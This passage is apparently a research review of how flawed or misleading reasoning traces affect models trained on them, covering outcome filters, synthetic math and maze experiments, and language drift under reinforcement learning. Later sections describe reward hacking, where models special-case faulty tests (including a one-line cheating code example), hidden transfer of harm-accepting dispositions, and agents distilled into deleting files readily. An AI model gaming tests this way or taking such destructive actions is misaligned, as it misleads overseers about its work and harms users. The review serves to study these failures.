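The filter first runs DeepSeek-R1 over a solution and computes the entropy of its prediction for each next token. Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p* over the possible tokens, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads across more tokens. The filter cuts the solution into five segments at points of high entropy, spaced well apart. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a much smaller model, then tries to finish the problem eight times given the first segment, eight times given the first two, and so on up to the first four. The filter withholds the last segment because it might give away the answer. It keeps the solution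 only if the success rate never falls as more segments are added. For example, a solution that leads to 2, 4, 4 and 7 successes passes, but 4, 6, 3 and 7 would fail because of the drop from 6 to 3.

The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests. The filter in the "random cuts" version works the same way but splits the solutions at random points.

| Student and dataset | All solutions | Filtered | Filtered with random cuts |
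|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 25.9% | 28.3% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NuminaMath | 32.5% | 35.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 25.2% | 27.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 40.9% | 46.1% | 40.7% |

The filter cut MetaMathQA from 395,000 solutions to 344,000 and NuminaMath from 859,000 to 480,000, so the students improved with less data. The averages depend heavily on AMC23, which has only 40 problems but counts as much as each of the other tests. Without it, the gains are 1.3 to 3.6 points instead of 2.3 to 5.2.

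It is less clear that the gains come from removing flawed reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the discarded solutions were flawed, and a falling success rate is weak evidence of a flaw. If a solution is sound but the small model has an even chance of success after every segment, the solution passes only about 11% of the time, because luck alone usually makes the count of successes fall at some point. A solution to a problem the small model always gets right passes every time. The filter also sets aside problems the small model never solved, whether the solution was bad or the problem was very hard. It therefore changes the dataset's difficulty as well as its quality.

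*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. The researchers showed Qwen3-4B-Instruct increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning. On 68% to 75% of problems, it succeeded at some point and then failed after reading more, so a model can go wrong even when the solution it is reading is good.

The random-cut version partly addresses these doubts. It discards similar numbers of solutions and relies on the same small model, yet it barely helps, so a smaller or easier dataset alone probably doesn't produce the gains. A random subset of the same size and difficulty would have been a better control.

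Some solutions in these datasets are certainly flawed. In one problem, a man takes two 2-gram antacids that are 5% zinc and *x* 1-gram antacids that are 15% zinc, for a total of 0.65 grams of zinc. The solution counts only one of the 2-gram antacids, finds *x* = 3.67, and rounds down to 3 on the grounds that people don't take fractions of a tablet. The correct equation, 0.2 + 0.15*x* = 0.65, gives exactly 3. Another solution uses the wrong kind of average, gets about 55 miles per hour, and then states the right answer, 58.

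Even the researchers' diagnoses can be wrong. A third problem gives a table of the days on which people can't attend a meeting and asks which day suits the most people. Li, Wang and colleagues fault the solution for counting absences instead of attendances, but the day with the fewest absences also has the most attendances. The solution's actual mistake is miscounting the absences on three of the five days.

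### When filtering by answer discards hard problems

Fan and colleagues argue that even an ordinary outcome filter can throw away useful data. To teach a reasoning model to write less, they had it attempt 1,000 hard problems and kept only as much of each trace as a simpler model needed to find the answer. If the simpler model never found it, they kept the whole trace. They then compared training on all 1,000 examples with training on only the 421 with correct answers.

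| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 421 with correct answers | 43.3% | 33.3% |

They attribute the gap to the filter removing long attempts at difficult problems. Filtering reduced the standard deviation of trace length from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. But the filtered set was also less than half the size, which could have contributed to the gap, and they did not train on a random sample of the same size (421 examples) for comparison.

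The gap may be mostly noise. Each test has 30 problems, so the difference is two problems on AIME and six on HMMT, a competition of similar difficulty. Every score corresponds to a whole number of problems, which suggests that each problem was attempted only once. The paper's main results average 16 attempts. There, what appears to be the same model trained on all 1,000 examples scores 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT. The HMMT score is no better than the filtered model's 33.3%. The idea that outcome filters remove hard problems is reasonable, but this experiment is weak evidence that losing those problems lowers accuracy.

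### Reasoning checked by running code

Jung and colleagues avoided filtering by building traces from correct steps. They ran Python programs through a debugger that recorded the value of every variable, then had Qwen3-32B turn the log into an ordinary explanation. They compared this with CodeI/O, an existing method in which the same model works out for itself what the program will do and gets feedback on whether its output was right.

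| | CodeI/O | Built from execution logs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs in the data | 87.3% | 98.3% |
| Examples with correct steps | 73.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after training (56.7% before) | 56.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training (58.2% before) | 57.8% | 61.5% |

OpenAI's o3 model judged the steps in 200 examples. If 27% of the CodeI/O examples have a wrong step and 12.7% have a wrong output, at least 14% must be flawed but successful. The same subtraction gives at least 7% for the examples built from logs. One of the flawed but successful CodeI/O examples lists the arrangements of the letters in "hrf", writes "rhn" instead of "rhf", and still ends with the correct list. The new method thus reduced both flawed successes and wrong answers, so the accuracy gain can't be credited to either reduction alone.

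Most of the gain for the 8-billion-parameter model comes from one coding benchmark, where it scored 58.2% against 37.1%. On the other six benchmarks, the average advantage is 0.7 points. The students also wrote shorter responses and hit the length limit less often. On LiveBench, one of the test suites, the larger model hit it 54 times instead of 83. A response that is cut off usually has no final answer, so part of the improvement may come from finishing within the limit.

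### Controls for length, size and difficulty

A few studies include the comparisons that these experiments lack. Li, Xi and colleagues found that removing heavily branching traces helped. They also tried removing the longest 20% of traces, and concluded that length did not explain the gain.

Filtering also shrinks a dataset, so a fair test needs a random subset of the same size as a control. *Dockerless* (2026) fine-tuned a coding agent on the 4,000 runs that a grading model ranked highest in a pool of 16,000. The agent solved 60.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. It solved 58.2% after training on 4,000 random runs and 58.8% after training on the whole pool. Selection mattered more than size, but its 2.4-point advantage over random runs is only 12 tasks, and the pool included failed runs as well as flawed successes.

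*OPV* (2025) estimates that 7% of 674,000 mathematics solutions whose answers had been checked contain errors in their reasoning. It recommends removing these solutions but does not test whether a model trained without them does better.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. They compared training sets of 512 tasks matched for difficulty, measured by how often the untrained model solved them. They found that 26% of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong, and wrote extra tests that caught about a quarter of these. Adding these tests made no detectable difference to the trained model's accuracy on new tasks, averaged over three training runs. Replacing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes raised accuracy by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks.

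The wrong fixes accepted in that experiment should be worse to learn from than flawed reasoning that reaches a right outcome. But the extra tests lowered the share of wrong fixes only from about 26% to 21%, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

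## Models trained on traces that never derive the answer

Learned confabulation, the habit of writing reasoning that doesn't support the answer, is hard to measure in ordinary solutions because people and judge models often disagree about which steps are valid. Researchers have therefore trained small models from scratch on artificial problems where a program can check every step. Some of the training traces were scrambled, and others belonged to different problems. The models still answered most familiar problems correctly, but none of the traces they wrote were valid. Training on the scrambled or mismatched traces helped on some tasks but not on others.

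### Word problems that a program can check

Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a generator of word problems that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*. All its arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. One problem, lightly reworded, gives four facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
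- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. A valid trace takes five steps.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | Given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
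| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant, and the problem never states the last two quantities directly.

To pass the checker, a trace must define every quantity before using it, use exactly the right quantities in each step, get the arithmetic right, and end with the requested quantity. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 fails the arithmetic check, and adding manatees instead of salivary glands in the fourth step fails for using the wrong quantity. The program marks the final answer separately.

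The models have 124 million parameters and the same basic design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each was trained on about 51 million problems that needed at most 15 operations, then tested on problems that needed up to 23. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a single zero in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero.

### Scrambling part of every trace

For the dose experiment, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the words and numbers in the first part of each trace. They left the rest of the trace and the answer intact, so an outcome filter would keep every example. The dose is the share of each trace that they shuffled, and no training set mixed shuffled examples with clean ones.

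| Sentences scrambled | Tokens scrambled | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% | 21% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% | 29% | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 75% | 61% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Trace from another problem | – | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
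| No trace | – | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

At the 10% dose, accuracy matched that of clean training, even on problems longer than any in the training data. The two-point lead at 23 operations is noise, since two clean models trained the same way differed by more than ten points at that length.

None of the models trained on scrambled traces wrote a valid trace. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because they learned to begin with a scrambled block, which fails the check whatever follows it. At the lowest dose, the scrambled part is also the easiest. A trace must define each quantity before using it, so the first sentence cannot depend on any other quantity and often just copies a number from the problem.

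The scrambled blocks can also contain correct results. In one trace from the 30% model, the first readable sentence uses 13 as the number of supermarkets on Wall Street, a number the problem doesn't state. One chain has 22 supermarkets there and another has 15 + 22 = 37, which is 14 modulo 23. The total is 22 + 14 = 36, which is 13 modulo 23. The numbers 22, 14 and 13 all appear in the scrambled block. In another trace, the model took 5 from the block when the correct value was 19, and the error carried through to its answer. The later steps seem to rely on numbers in text that no reader could follow.

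This helps explain the 30% model's large advantage over the model with no trace on 15-operation problems. At 50% scrambling, the advantage over no trace disappeared beyond the training range. Models trained with 75% or more scrambled mostly failed to finish their responses to long problems, so their near-zero scores there mainly reflect a failure to stop. Within the training range, complete scrambling was worse than no trace.

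### Traces that belong to other problems

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces swapped between problems. In one test problem, a bass has 11 of a certain bone, a shark has the same number of another, and the task is to find how many bones the shark has. The model wrote three steps about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, each with the value 0, and then gave the correct answer, 11. For a problem about lizards, it wrote almost the same three steps and again gave the correct answer, 7.

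This model answered 81.7% of problems in the training range correctly, while the model trained without traces scored 87.6%. All four models trained on swapped traces scored between 79.9% and 81.7%. The irrelevant traces therefore seem to have lowered accuracy slightly, although the no-trace figure comes from a single run. This is possibly because the models spent much of their training learning to predict irrelevant text.

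The overall score is high because nearly half the test problems need four operations or fewer, and both kinds of model answered almost all of those correctly. On problems needing 11 operations, models scored 30% with swapped traces, 49% with no trace and 100% with clean traces. Beyond the training range, models with swapped traces or no trace scored only slightly higher than a model that always answered 0. So on iGSM, a model can solve short problems without a usable trace but needs a trace with the right content to solve long ones.

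Wrong steps can even help if the trace corrects them. In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) inserted errors into iGSM solutions and followed each one immediately with its correction. Accuracy rose with the error rate within a reasonable range, and models still improved when about half of the steps had an inserted error. These models rarely made mistakes in their own solutions. The corrections had to be in the training data from the start. Adding them later through lightweight fine-tuning, which updates only a small part of the model, barely helped.

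### Invalid traces after clean training

The model trained only on valid traces also wrote some invalid ones. At 15 operations, the limit of its training data, 20 of its 4,047 right answers (0.5%) had an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23.

Training on clean traces can also produce invalid traces with right answers. On familiar problems, the rate is only 0.5% after clean training, compared with 100% after training on scrambled or swapped traces. On the hardest problems, clean training produces so many that an invalid trace is much weaker evidence of what was in the training data.

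Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 384 (51%) passed every syntactic and arithmetic check. Almost all of these were invalid because a step used the wrong quantity, which a reader checking only the arithmetic would miss. Most of the others had a malformed step, such as one that used an undefined symbol. None were invalid because of an arithmetic error.

Traces that contained a wrong quantity but reached the right answer usually did so by coincidence. In 234 cases, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or the step gave the same result, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. In a few, the error cancelled out, as in one trace that calculated 15 animals in a park instead of 6. The next quantity was 5 more than that total, and the answer was 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 whatever the total, so the answer was still 9 ×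 5 = 45, or 22 modulo 23.

With only 23 possible values and many zeros, such coincidences are probably more common in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic. The 31.6% also depends on the model. On problems with 23 operations, the original model that Ye and colleagues trained on the same kind of data gave a right answer with a valid trace 76.8% of the time, compared with 39.7% for Puduppully and colleagues' model. At most 23.2% of the original model's right answers could therefore have had an invalid trace.

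Validity also remained a good predictor of accuracy. At 23 operations, Puduppully and colleagues' clean model reached the right answer in 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones.

### Mazes solved after irrelevant searches

*Beyond Semantics* was the first study to train models on swapped traces, and the irrelevant traces helped greatly. Valmeekam trained models of about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. At each point, A* explores the cell with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining, then adds that cell's neighbours to the list of cells to consider. A program can replay a trace and flag any illegal operation, such as exploring a wall.

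One group of models trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, and another on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. In the swapped condition, each maze kept its correct path but came with the search record of a different maze. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved.

| Training mazes | Trace | Mazes without loops | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
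| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Models trained on swapped traces outperformed those trained on correct ones in nine of ten comparisons across five types of test maze. The advantage on random walls held with a second random seed. The swapped models produced no valid traces. On familiar mazes, 98% of the correct paths from the clean loop-free model had a valid trace, as did 81% of those from the clean random-wall model.

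Surprisingly, correct traces led to worse results than irrelevant ones, perhaps partly because a real search is hard to follow. A search can run to thousands of tokens, and the clean models often kept writing until they ran out of space without giving a path. Malformed traces made up 31% to 36% of the clean models' responses but only 4% to 10% of the swapped models'. The swapped models may have done better partly because they reached the answer more often.

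Swapped traces failed on long iGSM problems but not on unfamiliar mazes. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because longer iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence, whereas the new mazes change the layout within a grid of fixed size. The form of the answer may also matter. The model can work out a maze path move by move as it writes the answer, but an iGSM answer is a single number, so the model can't work it out in steps as it writes.

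Valmeekam also varied the share of examples with swapped traces, in training sets of 50,000 loop-free mazes. Accuracy fell at first as the share rose, then recovered, and the fully swapped model matched or beat the clean one. Models with 25%, 50% and 75% of traces swapped solved 65%, 62% and 60% of familiar mazes. The loss of correct traces cannot fully explain the dip, because accuracy recovered when none were left. Valmeekam infers that consistency matters more than correctness. The mixed sets are more relevant to developers, because an outcome filter lets through some flawed traces along with many sound ones.

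### Reinforcement learning raises accuracy but not validity

Valmeekam then trained these models further with reinforcement learning. The table gives results on the type of maze each model had trained on. Validity is the percentage of correct paths that came with a valid trace.

| Model before reinforcement learning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Validity before | Validity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
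| Without loops, correct traces | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Without loops, swapped traces | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% swapped (smaller set) | 64.7 | 82.5 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| 50% swapped (smaller set) | 61.8 | 87.9 | 81.2 | 73.6 |
| 75% swapped (smaller set) | 60.0 | 91.2 | 30.3 | 13.2 |

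Accuracy rose in every case. Validity improved in the 25% mix, but elsewhere it fell or barely changed. With random walls, the clean model's validity fell so far that the share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace dropped from 46% to 39%, even though accuracy rose. After reinforcement learning, models trained on mixes with more swapped traces were more accurate but produced fewer valid traces.

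In the grade-school experiment, Misra and colleagues restored accuracy after corrupted fine-tuning but did not check whether the models' reasoning recovered too. The maze results show that accuracy can recover even when reasoning does not.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the final answer, a model's written reasoning can drift arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward. Fine-tuning on fixed examples limits that drift. The proof doesn't predict how far any particular model will drift.

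### Do traces carry meaning?

The best argument that traces can work without meaning is that writing more tokens gives a model more computation and somewhere to store intermediate results. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, does a limited amount of computation for each token. Neither purpose requires text that makes sense to a reader. The 30% scrambled model and the jump from 10% to 83% when loop-free maze models trained on irrelevant searches both fit this account. Valmeekam speculates that a trace may act like extra text in the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely.

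But the scrambled iGSM blocks contained correct intermediate values, so they had relevant content even though they were unreadable. When Puduppully and colleagues removed that content by swapping traces, the benefit disappeared. The maze results are stronger evidence that traces can help without containing any information about the problem.

Ye and colleagues, by contrast, argue that models trained on iGSM learn to plan. Their models solved problems longer than any they had seen in training and almost never calculated an unnecessary quantity. They also trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. Before the model wrote its first step, the classifier could identify which quantities the answer required, with 99.8% accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on those with 23. Even before the model had read the question,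 its activations showed how the quantities depended on one another. When a solution did include an unnecessary step, the classifier had usually labelled that quantity as necessary, which suggests that the mistake arose before the model started writing.

Puduppully and colleagues object that short solutions are weak evidence of planning, because the training solutions were short too. When they trained a model on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations avoided unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training. (The longer traces lowered accuracy at 15 operations but raised it at 23, from 58% to 69%.)

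They also point out that every training question asks for the last quantity in the chain of calculations, so a model could seem to plan when it was only following the chain to its end. To test this, they asked about a different quantity in the same problem. In the manatee example, a model asked for salivary glands tended to go on to calculate the organs too. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant facts.

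These increases show that the way the training questions were posed shaped some of the model's behaviour, but they are small. At least 90% of the traces with right answers still had no unnecessary steps, whereas a model that always followed the chain to its end would have added them nearly every time. The model was evidently responding to the question it received, which supports Ye and colleagues on this point.

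The two sides also measure different things. A model might plan internally and still write an invalid trace. The classifier shows that the model's activations contain information about the plan, but it doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

An invalid trace can still be faithful, as with the second bakery solution. A trace that adds manatees to ilea when it should add salivary glands is faithful if the model really does the same when computing its answer. Nothing in the canned-peas traces, however, could explain an answer about shark bones. Puduppully and colleagues did not test faithfulness.

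### What carries over to pretrained models

Training from scratch lets researchers control everything a model has seen, so these experiments can show that a model can produce correct answers with invalid reasoning. They cannot show how often this happens in a large model pretrained on human writing, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly. Such a model can already solve many problems before it sees any flawed traces. It also usually sees thousands of flawed traces rather than the 51 million in the iGSM experiment, and real flawed traces look more like reasoning than scrambled text does.

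Valmeekam repeated the maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, and considers the results largely consistent with the earlier ones. Swapped traces raised accuracy on loop-free mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%, but fine-tuning with no trace raised it to 99.7%, so the benefit came from the correct paths and the irrelevant traces added nothing. On a second type of loop-free maze, with longer corridors, the model scored 99.3% with correct traces, 78.2% with none and 76.6% with swapped ones, so the content of the traces clearly mattered there.

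Results on reading questions are more mixed. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on traces that classified a question and cited the relevant facts. In the flawed version, both the category and the facts were wrong, but the answer was right. One model trained on the flawed version was asked to name a man's other employer in 1965–66. It cited a job from 1959, then correctly answered that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia.

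| Model and dataset | No trace | Correct trace | Wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO (web searches) | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI (short stories) | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
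| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't necessarily improve answers. The table supports this, but correct traces clearly beat no trace in only one row, so most of these tasks are a poor test of whether the content of useful reasoning matters. In that row, wrong traces produced about three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. The harm is easier to see in the traces the model writes. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B named the right category 47% of the time after training on correct traces and 20% after training on wrong ones.

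Some large pretrained models benefit from text with no relevant content. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) placed fixed filler, such as a list of animals, before the answers to simple arithmetic and coding questions. Accuracy rose by up to 13 points, though the gain was smaller than from ordinary reasoning. More computation on the question cannot fully explain the gain, because in one multiplication test the gain remained even when the researchers cut off the filler tokens' access to all earlier text, including the question.

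Filler is harder for small models to use. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites earlier work in which small transformers learned to benefit from filler only after training on worked steps that could be done in parallel. The steps in a long iGSM problem have to be done in order, which may be why irrelevant traces didn't help there.

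## Honest code written after reasoning about cheating

A trace can be bad training material even when its logic is sound, because the model considers cheating in it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) fine-tuned a model on only honest programs, but in some of the accompanying traces the model had thought about rigging its program to pass a faulty test. After the fine-tuning, the model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind.

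### One wrong test case

Each problem asks for a short Python function and lists some test cases, one of which is wrong. A correct function fails that test. To pass them all, the model has to special-case its program by adding code that checks for the faulty test's input and returns the incorrect output listed for it.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the training solutions. Its system prompt (instructions placed before the user's request) told it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. A judge model classified 28% of the solutions written with this prompt as cheating. Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each problem, picked one at random from those that did not cheat, and dropped the problem if all ten did. That left 146 examples. They then deleted the system prompt, so that each solution appeared to answer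 a plain request, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the result. They call this re-contextualization. For comparison, they trained a model on the same solutions with the prompt left in.

A normal outcome filter would have run the tests, kept the cheats and thrown away every honest solution. The "perfect labels" stand for an ideal check that most developers don't have, and the experiment tests whether even that check would be enough.

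However, the labels are perfect only about whether a solution cheats. One of ten randomly chosen solutions in the post is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of 0s and 1s. In the trace, the model correctly plans to count the 0s to the right of each 1, but the program counts the 0s to the left, so it returns 1 for the list [0, 1], which is already sorted.

### More cheating from honest examples

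On held-out problems from the same distribution, the model trained without the prompt cheated significantly more often than the untrained model, while the model trained with it cheated less often than the untrained model. Both learned from the same solutions, so the difference comes from deleting the prompt.

The fine-tuning loss suggests why. The model already gives remarks about passing the tests a high probability when the prompt is present, so training on them changes the model little. Without the prompt, the remarks are unlikely, and training pushes the model to make them unprompted.

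Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest solutions with the prompt deleted produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on solutions that all cheated. A reader objected, rightly it seems, that the two conditions differ in more than whether the solutions cheat. Ordinary training kept the prompt that asks for cheating, so that model may have learned to cheat mainly when told to. Cheating rose the most when the researchers deleted the prompt from the cheating solutions too, so honest solutions reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

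### What the traces contain

A judge model found that, across the 146 examples, 50% of the traces (about 73) mention the test cases, 32% (about 47) state an intention to pass them, and 20% (about 29) identify the incorrect one. These groups can overlap.

None of these figures exactly measures the amount of bad reasoning, since programmers normally intend to pass tests, and noticing that a test is wrong is good practice. Azarbal read ten random traces and judged two to be as suspicious as the worst examples in the post, one borderline and seven innocent. With such a small sample, the true share of suspicious traces could be well above or below 20%.

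One of the suspicious traces is for a function that returns the smallest of three whole numbers. The model first plans to use Python's built-in `min()`. It then notices that a test expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0, when the answer should be 0. To pass every test, it writes, "I could build a simple conditional structure" around the incorrect expectations, but it decides to implement the correct logic first. The program it submits is one line:

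`return min(x, y, z)`

A cheating version would have needed one more line, such as `if (x, y, z) == (10, 20, 0): return 20`. The model puts off that idea without ever rejecting it, and the trace ends before the model returns to it. A student that imitates the trace learns to raise the possibility of cheating without learning any reason to refuse.

In another, odder trace, the model concludes that a date function must handle special cases explicitly to pass tests that look wrong, and says it will write the function that way, but then writes an honest one. The stated plan and the code don't match, much like the equations and answers in Misra and colleagues' corrupted examples.

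### Imitation or hidden transfer

The simpler explanation is that the model imitates the reasoning it is trained on. It learns to think about the tests, and on a new problem this sometimes leads it to cheat. One reader suggested that a model's reasoning habits are easier to change than its final answers. If so, training would mostly change the reasoning, and the answers would change because the model tends to act on what it has written.

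The other explanation is hidden transfer, usually called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original finding by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher model prompted to love owls wrote number sequences and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. This worked mainly when teacher and student started as the same model. The perfect-labels experiment had the same setup, with a prompted GPT-4o-mini teaching an unprompted one, so even traces that never mention a test could pass on some of the prompt's effect.

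To separate the two, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. The effect should have disappeared in those models if it depended entirely on hidden transfer between copies of one model.

| Model trained on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions | Cheating compared with before, prompt deleted | Compared with keeping the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose | Higher |
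| GPT-4o | Rose | Higher |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fell from a high starting rate | Higher |
| GPT-4.1 | Fell from a high starting rate | Higher |

In every model, deleting the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that hidden transfer does not explain the whole effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so hidden transfer may explain part of it there.

The two falls make sense if training makes the model consider cheating more often but, because every example ends with honest code, also makes it less likely to go through with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model considers cheating on 20% of problems and cheats on half of those, for a rate of 10%. If training raises the first figure to 40% and lowers the second to 40%, the rate rises to 16%. Suppose another model considers cheating on 90% of problems and cheats on 80% of those, for a rate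 of 72%. It has little room to consider cheating more often, so if the first figure stays at 90% and the second drops to 40%, the rate falls to 36%. The same training set can thus raise or lower cheating depending on the model, which makes it hard to name a single tolerable dose.

### How a trait can pass through unrelated text

Blank and colleagues offer a fairly concrete account of hidden transfer. Let *h*(*x*) be a model's internal activations on an input *x*. They measured how much a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts those activations, on average:

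*v*(teacher) = average of [*h*(trait prompt + *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt + *x*)]

They then measured the shift that fine-tuning had produced in the student, using the neutral prompt throughout:

*v*(student) = average of [*h* after training − *h* before training]

The two shifts pointed in similar directions. Adding the student's shift to the untrained model made it express the trait, and undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. So the student seems to learn an internal shift that imitates the effect of the missing prompt. When no single shift could approximate a prompt's effect, the trait did not transfer. Transfer also occurred only with lightweight fine-tuning, not when training updated the whole model.

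Under this account, transfer between different models should be poor, because each model represents concepts in its own way. Blank and colleagues tested this indirectly with a Qwen model and an OLMo model. Adding a trait's push to a model reliably helped it predict text it had written under the trait prompt, but helped much less reliably with the other model's text.

The signal seems to be concentrated in relatively few tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly removes the transfer. The paper also notes that most studies use teachers that favour the trait, so their results don't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. This distinction matters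 for the coding experiment too, because a model may cheat more after becoming more focused on tests, without becoming more inclined to cheat.

### Hidden transfer between different models

Later evidence weakens the cross-model test's assumption that hidden transfer needs closely related models. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B as teachers, one inclined to risk harm to people to meet a business objective and one inclined to avoid that risk. Both teachers then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only correct responses, matched the questions across teachers, and trained smaller student models on each set. They then recorded how often the students avoided the harmful action in workplace scenarios.

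| Student | Positions left out of training | Avoided harm, cautious teacher | Avoided harm, harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
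| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Granite, an IBM model from a different family than the teachers, still took on their dispositions. Divergence tokens made up only about 2% of the text, but leaving them out removed 59% of Granite's gap and 29% of Qwen's. Most were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather", which nobody reading the traces would flag. The effect was weaker and less regular with teachers based on a Mistral model, and there was no consistent effect on whether students complied with harmful requests.

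These traces contain no visible flaw and lead to correct answers, so a filter that checked every step would keep them. The result means that a rise in GPT-4o's cheating in the coding experiment does not prove that GPT-4o imitated visible reasoning. However, Tang and Yen drew on a pool of 16,364 questions, and it is less clear that 146 examples could pass a hidden trait from one model to another.

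An experiment with agents shows that a small training set can be enough to transfer unsafe behavior, at least when teacher and student are the same model. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to delete files and accounts readily, had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. This left 64 to 245 plans, depending on the training run. Students trained on them chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

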